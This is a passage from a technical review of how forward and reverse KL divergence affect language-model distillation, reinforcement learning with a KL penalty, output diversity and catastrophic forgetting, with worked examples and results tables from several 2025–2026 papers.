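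Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, keep reverse KL alone but change the balance between its cross-entropy and entropy terms. At each position, their loss is

−λ Σ q(j) log p(j) + (1 − λ) Σ q(j) log q(j)

If the student can set its logits freely, its best fit is proportional to p(j) raised to the power λ/(1 − λ). When λ is one half, the loss is half of ordinary reverse KL and the best fit is the teacher's distribution. A larger λ makes the best fit sharper than the teacher's distribution.

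Li and colleagues set λ to 1 − H(p)/log V, where V is the vocabulary size, and describe this as a way to imitate the teacher less strictly where it is uncertain. In practice, the formula makes the target sharper than the teacher almost everywhere. The power applied to the teacher's probabilities falls below one only if the teacher's entropy is more than half of log V. With Qwen3's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the teacher would have to be more uncertain than if it were choosing evenly among 390 tokens. For a teacher with probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the power is about 11.7 and the target is roughly (0.93, 0.07, 0.00).

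This method still did much better than ordinary reverse KL. On MATH-500, it raised Avg@8 from 14.6% to 47.8% and Pass@8 from 53.4% to 71.4%, while the method that adds forward KL at uncertain positions reached 40.7% and 66.0%. Both gains are very large, although the first method sharpens the target and the second broadens the student. The plain reverse-KL run was probably unusually weak, so the comparison does not show which change a student needs. But it shows that a sharper target need not lower Pass@k, since sharpening can also remove errors.

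The gains were smaller on instruction-following tests, where the average overlap with reference answers rose from 18.1 to 21.6 for GPT-2, from 24.0 to 25.7 for TinyLLaMA and from 28.4 to 29.6 for Qwen3. Li and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between the student's and teacher's entropies. Their method reduced this gap for GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, but for Qwen3, ordinary reverse KL had a smaller gap (0.255 compared with 0.275) despite its lower score.

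### Entropy collapse in self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution to the problem. Seeing a solution makes the model more certain about what to write, so the teacher has lower entropy than the student. Learning to imitate the teacher lowers the student's entropy, and the next teacher is a copy of this student.

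Zucchet and Linderman studied this cycle with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. They varied the weight of the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the two KL directions. Entropy fell steadily as the weight moved from forward towards reverse KL, and collapsed at reverse KL. Shorter experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K gave the same ordering. In these experiments, at a learning rate that suited the divergences closer to forward KL, reverse KL left the model less accurate than it was before training.

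Entropy collapse depends on how the teacher is updated as well as on the direction of the KL. With a weight halfway between forward and reverse KL, entropy also collapsed if the teacher was always the latest version of the student. Freezing the teacher prevented this, as did having it follow the student slowly, as a moving average of the student's weights. As long as entropy did not collapse, the settings differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points.

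In this collapse, the target itself becomes narrower during training, so even a student that copied its teacher perfectly at every step would lose entropy. In the classical example, by contrast, the target stays fixed and a restricted family cannot match it.

### Lower entropy and missing modes

Reverse KL produced lower entropy than forward KL in all of these distillation experiments that compared the two on entropy. In the classical example, mode-seeking means covering one peak and neglecting another, but a student can lose entropy without neglecting a peak. Suppose the teacher gives two correct approaches a probability of 0.45 each and two mistakes 0.05 each. A student that gives the correct approaches 0.5 each and never makes the mistakes keeps both modes, yet its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with the teacher's 1.02.

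Average entropy per token is also a poor measure of the variety of whole responses. By the same chain rule, the entropy of a distribution over responses is the sum of the next-token entropies along a response, averaged over the model's own responses. A student with a quarter of another model's entropy per token and responses four times as long has the same total entropy. Long responses can also lower the average per token, because they may start to repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict. Zucchet and Linderman averaged over all tokens, which gives long responses more weight. They note that averaging within each response first can reverse the sign of a change in the average.

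Pass@k comes closer to measuring the variety of solutions, but a student that always used algebra would still have a perfect Pass@k if algebra always worked. None of these studies counted distinct correct solutions. The fall in uncertain tokens from 18.5% to 6.8% suggests that students lose decision points, but the two figures come from different texts because each model was measured on its own output.

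The clearest case of a student keeping one mode and neglecting another comes from a side experiment in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. The experimenters told the teacher to reason in Spanish and measured how often the student did so after distillation. Three of the four objectives made the student switch to Spanish almost completely. Under the fourth, reverse KL on the student's own text, the student mostly kept writing in English. The paper suggests that when a response begins in English, the teacher still assigns a high probability to continuing in English, so the student can match the teacher without ever learning to respond in Spanish.

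The student's use of English is mode-seeking, but English was presumably a minor mode for a teacher instructed to write in Spanish, and the student stayed there because it had started there. If the teacher began in English with a probability of 0.1 and the student always did, the student's sequence-level reverse KL would be 2.3 even if it matched the teacher at every later token. Always starting in Spanish would reduce this to 0.1, and copying the teacher's mixture would reduce it to zero. However, a student that almost never writes a Spanish first token gets very little gradient towards either change.

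## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Distillation takes its target distribution from the teacher, while in reinforcement learning the reward and the penalty for moving away from a reference model together define the target. With the usual penalty, training minimises reverse KL to that target. Reinforcement learning often makes models more accurate but less varied. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of variety comes from the target, the direction of KL or the limits of the model.

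### How a reward defines a target

Write R(y) for the reward of a response y and ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. As before, q is the trained model and p is the target, which now differs from the reference. Training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / ref(y)]

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) [log q(y) − log ref(y) − R(y)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). Dividing that product by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

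p(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q||p)

Z does not depend on q, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that this also holds if q must come from a restricted family. A model that cannot represent p therefore maximises the penalised reward by getting as close to p as it can in reverse KL.

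Suppose a maths problem has three possible responses: a correct algebraic solution, a correct geometric one and a wrong answer. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.2, the factor for correct responses is e⁵, or about 148, and the target is (0.847, 0.141, 0.012). As β goes to zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, here (0.857, 0.143, 0).

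### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the distribution that solves this problem perfectly is diverse at all. Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

log [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] = log [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

If the reference gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the better response is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. With β = 0.1, it is only 2.7 times as likely. When a learned reward model scores the responses, a gap of 0.1 may be just an error in that model, but at a low β the target still gives the lower-scoring response almost no probability.

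If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears, so the two correct solutions in the example keep their reference ratio of six to one at any β. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely but does not make the rarer correct solution more likely relative to the more common one.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely under the target. In a simulation with 100 possible outcomes, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one region a reward of 0.75 and a region less likely under the reference a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the more likely region changes at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

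In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, GX-Chen and colleagues say that the regulariser sets both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. They add that low β and equal verifiable rewards tend to produce a target concentrated on one high-reward region, whatever the optimisation algorithm. For unequal rewards at low β, this follows directly from the formula. But if all correct responses earn the same reward, the target favours some of them over others only as much as the reference does.

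When rewards are 0 or 1, the target gives every correct response at least as much probability as the reference does. It multiplies the reference probability of a correct response by exp(1/β)/Z, which is at least one because Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the reference and so cannot exceed exp(1/β). A model that reached the target would therefore match or beat the reference on Pass@k for every k. The target cannot explain why trained models often fall below the reference when k is large.

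### A forward-KL penalty

One could instead penalise KL(ref||q), which Tang and Munos found some code does by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the reward is constant, the gradient of the resulting objective is not a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target, so this is not forward-KL training even though the penalty is a forward KL.

The derivatives show why. For a fixed target h, the derivative of forward KL with respect to q(y) is −h(y)/q(y). For the reward with a forward-KL penalty, it is R(y) + β ref(y)/q(y). The reward term is not divided by q(y) because the expected reward is still an average over the model's own responses. The two expressions could match only if the target changed along with q.

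At the optimum, this derivative has the same value, Λ, for every response. Solving for q gives

q(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the maths example with β = 0.2, Λ is 1.08 and the optimum is (0.754, 0.126, 0.120). The correct solutions again keep their ratio of six to one, but the wrong answer has ten times the probability that it has in the reverse-KL target.

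This optimum is much less sensitive to reward gaps. Suppose two responses have reference probabilities of 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the better response is about 200 times as likely as the other, instead of e¹⁰⁰ times. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference, not on the type of KL. Their conclusion holds here in the sense that both optima strongly favor the better response. But a response with a probability of about 1 in 200 will usually appear within a few hundred samples, while one with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ practically never will.

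True forward-KL training towards p would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from p, which are hard to get. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods approximate this when they sample many responses and train on those with high rewards.

### Changing the rewards to widen the target

If the target is the problem, one can repair it by changing the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for a good response and, among the good responses in a batch, takes the one most likely under the reference as the anchor z. Every good response then gets the reward

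R(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(y)]

while other rewards stay the same. The extra reward exactly cancels the reference's preference for z, so the reverse-KL target gives all good responses the same probability. In the maths example, the geometric solution's reward rises from 1 to 1.36.

| β = 0.2 | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 |
| Optimum, reverse-KL penalty | 0.847 | 0.141 | 0.012 |
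| Optimum, forward-KL penalty | 0.754 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| Optimum, reverse-KL penalty with MARA | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.007 |

The cancellation is exact only for the reverse-KL penalty. With a forward-KL penalty, the same bonus overshoots in this example, giving geometry 0.74 and algebra 0.16, but GX-Chen and colleagues report equal shares for both penalties in their simulations.

In the first test of MARA on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received the same reward for either answer if the format was correct. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. Since MARA changes only the rewards, this is good evidence that the target distribution matters.

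The collapse in the ordinary runs is harder to attribute to the target. The two answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the reference's ratio between them. If the reference wrote 2 one time in five, a model that never writes 2 favors the other answer much more strongly than the target does, and any run that settled on 2 favors the answer the target makes less likely.

In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model. They then scored its responses with a different reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

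| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is distinguishable from the ordinary methods, and just barely. The ordinary methods hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse for MARA to prevent. Semantic diversity fell in every trained model, including both versions with MARA. The rewards on new prompts are the better result.

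In two drug-design tasks with models that write molecules as text, MARA produced a somewhat larger number of distinct high-reward molecules on average (6,834 compared with 6,569 in one task), but broader structural diversity stayed about the same.

### The case against reverse KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL, because it is mode-seeking, narrows the range of solutions a model produces, and that a mass-covering divergence would preserve that range. They train with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.

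Their method, DPH-RL, starts by sampling eight responses to each training prompt from the reference. Prompts that the reference nearly always gets right form an easy set, and the rest form a hard set. On the hard prompts, the model trains on reward alone, with no KL term. On the easy prompts, it gets no reward and minimises a divergence from the reference, using correct responses saved before training. The forward-KL version therefore amounts to combining reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the reference's correct answers. The paper compares it to experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old examples.

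The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. These are the results on the test set of the same benchmark, BIRD, where "single answer" means always taking the most likely token:

| Method | Single answer | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
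| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 |

These numbers do not support the paper's statement that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity. Adding reverse KL raised Pass@16 by four points over no KL, and up to 16 samples it did as well as forward KL. DPH-RL scored higher with more samples, up to 256 per question, and its lead was much larger on tasks that were not in the training data. When training was on maths instead, the results depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average Pass@k over seven test sets was 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL, both above the original model's 65.4. For Llama, the two averages were 49.6 and 54.4, both below the original model's 55.1.

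The comparison does not isolate the effect of KL direction. The forward-KL version also uses text from the reference model instead of the model being trained, keeps only correct responses, and applies the divergence to a different set of prompts. Any of these differences could protect the model's range of solutions. The choice of prompts does matter. When the Jensen–Shannon version applied both the reward and the divergence to every prompt, Pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the original model's score, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO's.

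In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues looked at modes more directly. They built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five recognisable styles, trained it, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most outputs were in one style, while the forward-KL model kept several. The target distribution is unlikely to explain this collapse. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a small β, a style's share of the target is proportional to its share under the reference times its accuracy. If two styles are equally common under the reference, one that is right 50% of the time therefore has nearly as large a share of the target as one that is right 60% of the time.

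The DMPO method is also based on the view that reverse KL causes collapse. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO corresponds to reverse KL at a temperature of zero, where the target distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. But with that target, forward KL would lead to the same response, so this part of their argument is closer to GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation than to the mode-seeking one.

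DMPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where the temperature α is about 1. It computes the model's own shares of the group from the average log-probability per token, and adds a term to the ordinary GRPO loss that pulls the two sets of shares together. The paper describes this term as an approximation to forward KL, but for stability DMPO uses the mean squared difference between the shares, which is the same in both directions. All the responses come from the model itself, so a solution that the model no longer produces cannot enter the group.

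The experiments used ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares a solution with that of a heuristic solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. On problems shown as images, the average ratio was 43.1% for DMPO and 38.4% for GRPO. On text versions, it was 43.9% for DMPO and 40.1% for GRPO. On maths tests, DMPO had an average accuracy of 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

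DMPO improves solution quality, but the gains provide little evidence about forward KL or diversity. Without the GRPO term, DMPO's quality ratio on the image problems was 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone. Replacing the squared difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%. DMPO also had lower entropy during training than GRPO, which the paper interprets as "structured diversity". Better solutions may reflect wider exploration, but the quality ratio does not measure how many different solutions the model finds.

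### Changing only the divergence

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-controlled comparison, changing only the divergence while the target stays fixed as the reference model's distribution with wrong answers removed. Its method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1, the opposite of Minka's numbering.

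The model samples responses and weights each correct one by approximately

(p(y) / q(y))^(1 − α)

Suppose the model gives a correct proof a quarter of its target probability. The proof's weight is 4 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5 and 1.001 at α = 0.999. Low values of α therefore give more weight to correct responses whose probability has fallen below its target, while values near 1 weight all correct responses almost equally, as ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty does. In practice, the method caps the weights to keep training stable.

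They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. On 200 test problems, α = 0.25 gave the best Pass@256 of all the methods, and models trained with α close to 1 were about as accurate on a single attempt as those trained with GRPO and similar methods. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty did far better than the original model at Pass@1 but worse at Pass@16. For one problem, it wrote the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, only three problems that the original model could solve became unsolvable within the sampling budget, but fewer problems became easy.

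The target was the same for every value of α, so it cannot explain why the results differed. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approximate the target "within a restricted parametric family". However, a strong reverse-KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved coverage in their experiments, though it reduced accuracy. Reverse KL can therefore preserve diversity as a penalty, even if it narrows the model when used to measure the distance to a target.

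### A model that cannot represent its target

Dymetman, a co-author of that paper, explains how a restricted family would produce the collapse. With rewards of 0 and 1, one can compare any two policies q and q′ by

KL(q||p) − KL(q′||p) = KL(q||ref) − KL(q′||ref) − [accuracy(q) − accuracy(q′)] / β

At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 10 units of KL divergence from the reference. If the model could represent the target, it could be both accurate and varied. If it cannot, the most accurate policies available to it may produce a narrow range of answers, because memorising one correct answer is easier than covering all correct answers in the right proportions.

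The usual values of β make this worse because they give a target that is almost perfectly accurate. If the reference is right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 already gives a target that is right 90% of the time.

A model with two styles shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the reference uses each style half the time, and its answers are right 60% of the time in style A and 50% in style B. Training can change how often the model uses each style, but the model is too weak to become more reliable within either one. With β = 0.01, the results are:

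| | Style A | Style B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1.00 |
| Best fit, reverse KL to the target | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.600 |
| Optimum with a forward-KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.595 |
| Best fit, forward KL to the target | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.555 |

The target is almost evenly divided between the two styles because it keeps the correct answers from both. The restricted model cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones, so under reverse KL it can only switch to the more reliable style, which it favors by a ratio of exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000 to one. The same may have happened in the five-style SQL experiment, if the styles differed in accuracy. Forward KL to the target keeps both styles but lowers accuracy by 4.5 points.

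Dymetman's own example uses three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. The reference model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on a single sequence. Entropy ends near 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered reference.

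The collapsed policy is almost always right, while the best forward-KL fit in the same family is right only 39% of the time. Reverse KL therefore gives the better policy for someone who needs one correct answer. Dymetman calls the collapsed policy dramatically worse than what the family can achieve, but is comparing policies by closeness to the filtered reference rather than by accuracy.

When Dymetman removed the restriction and let the model see both earlier tokens, the model could represent the target exactly, but training from the reference still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Here the path of training caused the collapse, as it did for the Gaussian mixtures whose components moved to the same peak.

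Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a result similar to the two-style example. They treat each solution strategy as one outcome with a fixed reward, and show that under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best distribution concentrates on a single strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, GRPO collapsed late in training with either penalty, and both accuracy and variety fell. A mass-covering penalty therefore does not always prevent collapse.

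### Telling the explanations apart

The mode-seeking and restricted-model explanations overlap, because reverse KL drops modes of its target only if the model cannot represent the target or training fails to reach it. The target explanation is easier to separate from these. On a task with few possible answers, one can estimate the target by sampling from the reference and weighting each answer by exp(R/β). If the trained model's proportions match the estimate, the lack of diversity comes from the target. If the model is much narrower than the estimate, it has lost diversity in some other way. This comparison would be easy to make on the task with the numbers 1 and 2.

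Another test changes the rewards but keeps the divergence, the model and the optimiser the same. If the model then moves towards its new target and becomes more varied, as in the MARA experiment, it was already able to represent a varied distribution. To test the mode-seeking explanation, an experiment would change the divergence and keep the target and the source of the samples fixed. The Lean experiments come closest to this and find an effect, but the effect could arise because the divergences have different best fits or because they lead training along different paths.

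To tell those two apart, one could first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on many correct responses from the reference. If the model does not become both accurate and varied even after a long run, limited capacity is a likely cause. If it does, training could continue with reverse KL and a small β. If the model then stays varied, that would show that the earlier collapse came from the path of training. Steady narrowing would suggest that the best reverse-KL fit within the family is itself narrow. In that case, a larger model should narrow less if it can represent the target better.

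Kruszewski and colleagues propose a similar test with α-DPG, in which α starts low and rises during training, but leave the experiment for future work. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at the high value throughout, the training path affects the outcome. If both models end up with the same coverage, the outcome depends on the best fit within the model family.

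## Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual rule about KL directions implies that supervised fine-tuning should cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, so it should keep some probability on every mode, including the ones that hold old skills. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, so it should move to one high-reward mode and abandon the others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as what we might "naively expect".

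The prediction is incomplete because minimizing forward KL trains the model to cover the modes of the target distribution, and in supervised fine-tuning the target is the new training data. If the old skills don't appear in that data, the loss doesn't penalize the model for losing them.

### Results for Llama and Qwen

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the opposite of the prediction. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion), each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured the change in accuracy on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two safety tests.

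Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A second version, Self-SFT, used correct responses written by the model itself before training. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each response with others to the same prompt. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others, both in percentage points, so a negative drop is an improvement.

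| Model and new task | SFT, gain / drop | REINFORCE, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
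| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT forgot the most in every row. It learned more than GRPO on IFEval, but on Countdown it learned less than half as much and still lost about 30 points on the other tasks. Self-SFT also forgot a lot. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

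### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a one-dimensional simulation. A Gaussian peak at −3 with 75% of the mass represents an old skill, and a peak at 3.5 with the other 25% represents a new one. They score each skill by overlap, the share of its peak that lies under the policy's curve, and stop training when overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9.

In the first version, the policy is a single Gaussian that starts on the old peak. When it moves to the new peak, it loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The usual rule also predicts more forgetting under reverse KL.

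Forward KL uses samples from the new peak, almost seven units from the centre of the policy's Gaussian. Widening the Gaussian raises its density there faster than moving it does. At the start, the gradient on the standard deviation is more than six times the gradient on the mean. The Gaussian therefore stretches, and part of it still covers the old peak when it reaches the new one. Reverse KL uses samples from the policy and pulls them all towards the new peak, so the Gaussian slides across without stretching. But a Gaussian can match the new peak exactly, so both directions have the same minimum, where the old skill is gone. The scores of 0.64 and 0.70 were measured partway to that minimum, so they reflect the different routes the two directions take to it.

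In the second version, the policy has two Gaussians, one near the old peak with 75% of the mass and one at 0.5 with 25%. Forward KL now loses 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL leaves the old peak largely intact.

Under forward KL, all the samples still come from the new peak. The nearer Gaussian stretches towards them, but the policy can also fit them better by moving mass from its old component to its new one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives the gradient for this shift with respect to the logit that sets the old component's weight β. The gradient is β minus the share of new samples that the policy attributes to the old component. That share is practically zero here, so the gradient is about 0.75 and the old weight falls. Once the new component fits, the loss is roughly −log(1 − β), which is 1.39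 at β = 0.75 and zero at β = 0. The paper proves that training continues until the old weight is zero, so the 0.12 is only the loss up to the stopping point.

Under reverse KL, three quarters of the samples come from the old component. If the target also contains the old peak, the policy and the target already agree there, so these samples barely change the policy. The other samples move the new component. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the remaining gradient on a correctly placed old peak shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the peaks.

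The number of peaks therefore matters because a single Gaussian has to leave the old peak to reach the new one, though stretching delays this. A policy with two peaks can keep one in place and move the other. Forward KL still moves probability away from the old peak, because the training data contain no samples from that peak.

### How far the simulation explains the result

The explanation for reverse KL works only if the old peak is part of the target. Chen and colleagues write that they minimised both objectives with respect to the new peak, but their appendix describes the target as the two-peak mixture. If the target were only the new peak, reverse KL would initially pull the old component's mean about seven times as strongly as the new component's, and the old peak would not survive. The single Gaussian has the opposite problem, because if the target included the old peak, the Gaussian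 would start near a local minimum of reverse KL and stay there. The two versions may therefore differ in their targets as well as in the number of peaks.

Forward KL can also keep the old peak if its data include old examples. According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, if a share λ of the training data comes from the old peak, the best weight for the old component is λ. Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum when they share the same two-peak target and the policy can represent it. The difference between them in the simulation therefore comes mostly from what each target contains.

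Reverse KL also causes forgetting in the simulation when the new component starts 4 to 6 units from its target instead of 3. The equivalent distance for a language model is hard to determine because tokens do not lie on a line.

A bigger difference is that the simulation puts both skills in one distribution, while a language model uses them on different prompts. If the model could set its logits independently at every prefix, training on the new prompts would not change its answers to the old ones, whether it used forward or reverse KL. Real models forget because they use the same weights for old and new prompts, which the simulation does not represent.

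### The role of on-policy data

Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects old skills. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that removing the penalty has no large effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the reverse-KL explanation, because without the penalty every policy that always earns the reward is optimal, and the objective no longer has a particular target that includes the old peak.

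The comparison with REINFORCE suggests that GRPO's way of scoring responses is not essential to low forgetting either. REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, which makes its low forgetting weaker evidence, but with Qwen on Countdown it learned about as much as SFT. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points there and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2.

Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. They tested this by having the model write new responses at the start of each epoch and training it on the correct ones with the ordinary supervised loss. The resulting model matched or beat SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. If the model wrote new responses before every update, this procedure would be equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, because the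 expected gradients are identical. The labels forward KL and reverse KL therefore don't predict how much the model will forget.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) relate forgetting to how far a model has moved from its starting point, measured as KL(start||trained) averaged over prompts from the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing SFT with GRPO (without a KL penalty) across many hyperparameter settings. The model kept its old skills almost unchanged under GRPO, but under SFT it lost more of them as it improved on the new task.

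They also trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A quadratic curve in KL(start||trained) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(trained||start) explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained 34–58%. For the language models, KL(start||trained) explained 71%.

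They then trained the network on the labels that keep it as close as possible to its starting point. Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "6" and 0.4 for odd digits. The closest accurate distribution keeps the ratio between the correct answers, giving 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "6", and its KL(trained||start) is 0.51. Always answering "6" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.30. SFT on the closest labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This SFT used forward KL and fixed data, so a method can retain old skills without reverse KL or on-policy data if its labels stay close to what the model already does.

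Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training finds such solutions by itself, because it reweights responses the model already gives. They compared methods with and without on-policy data, and with and without penalties for wrong answers. Only on-policy data reduced both forgetting and how far the model moved from its starting point.

The paper also gives a theorem in which policy gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 reaches the accurate policy closest to the starting policy. The argument treats training as alternating between keeping the correct responses and refitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps on softmax logits instead raise a correct response's logit in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier maths example, the model starts with probabilities of 0.30 for algebra, 0.05 for geometry and 0.65 for a wrong answer. When exact gradient training without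 a penalty reaches 99% accuracy, algebra is about 68 times as likely as geometry, whereas the closest policy would keep the original ratio of six. Reinforcement learning may therefore lose variety among correct answers even while staying closer to the starting policy than SFT on arbitrary labels does.

### Does distance from the start predict forgetting?

Later tests partly support the idea. Across their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(start||trained) and forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting. On MMLU, the small Llama had a larger divergence with SFT than with Self-SFT (48.4 versus 39.3) but forgot less (28.9 points versus 34.6). The amount of forgetting for a given divergence also differs between tasks. On Countdown,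 the same model had divergences of about 800 and 1,250 with the two supervised methods but forgot only about 25 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each correlation was computed from only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

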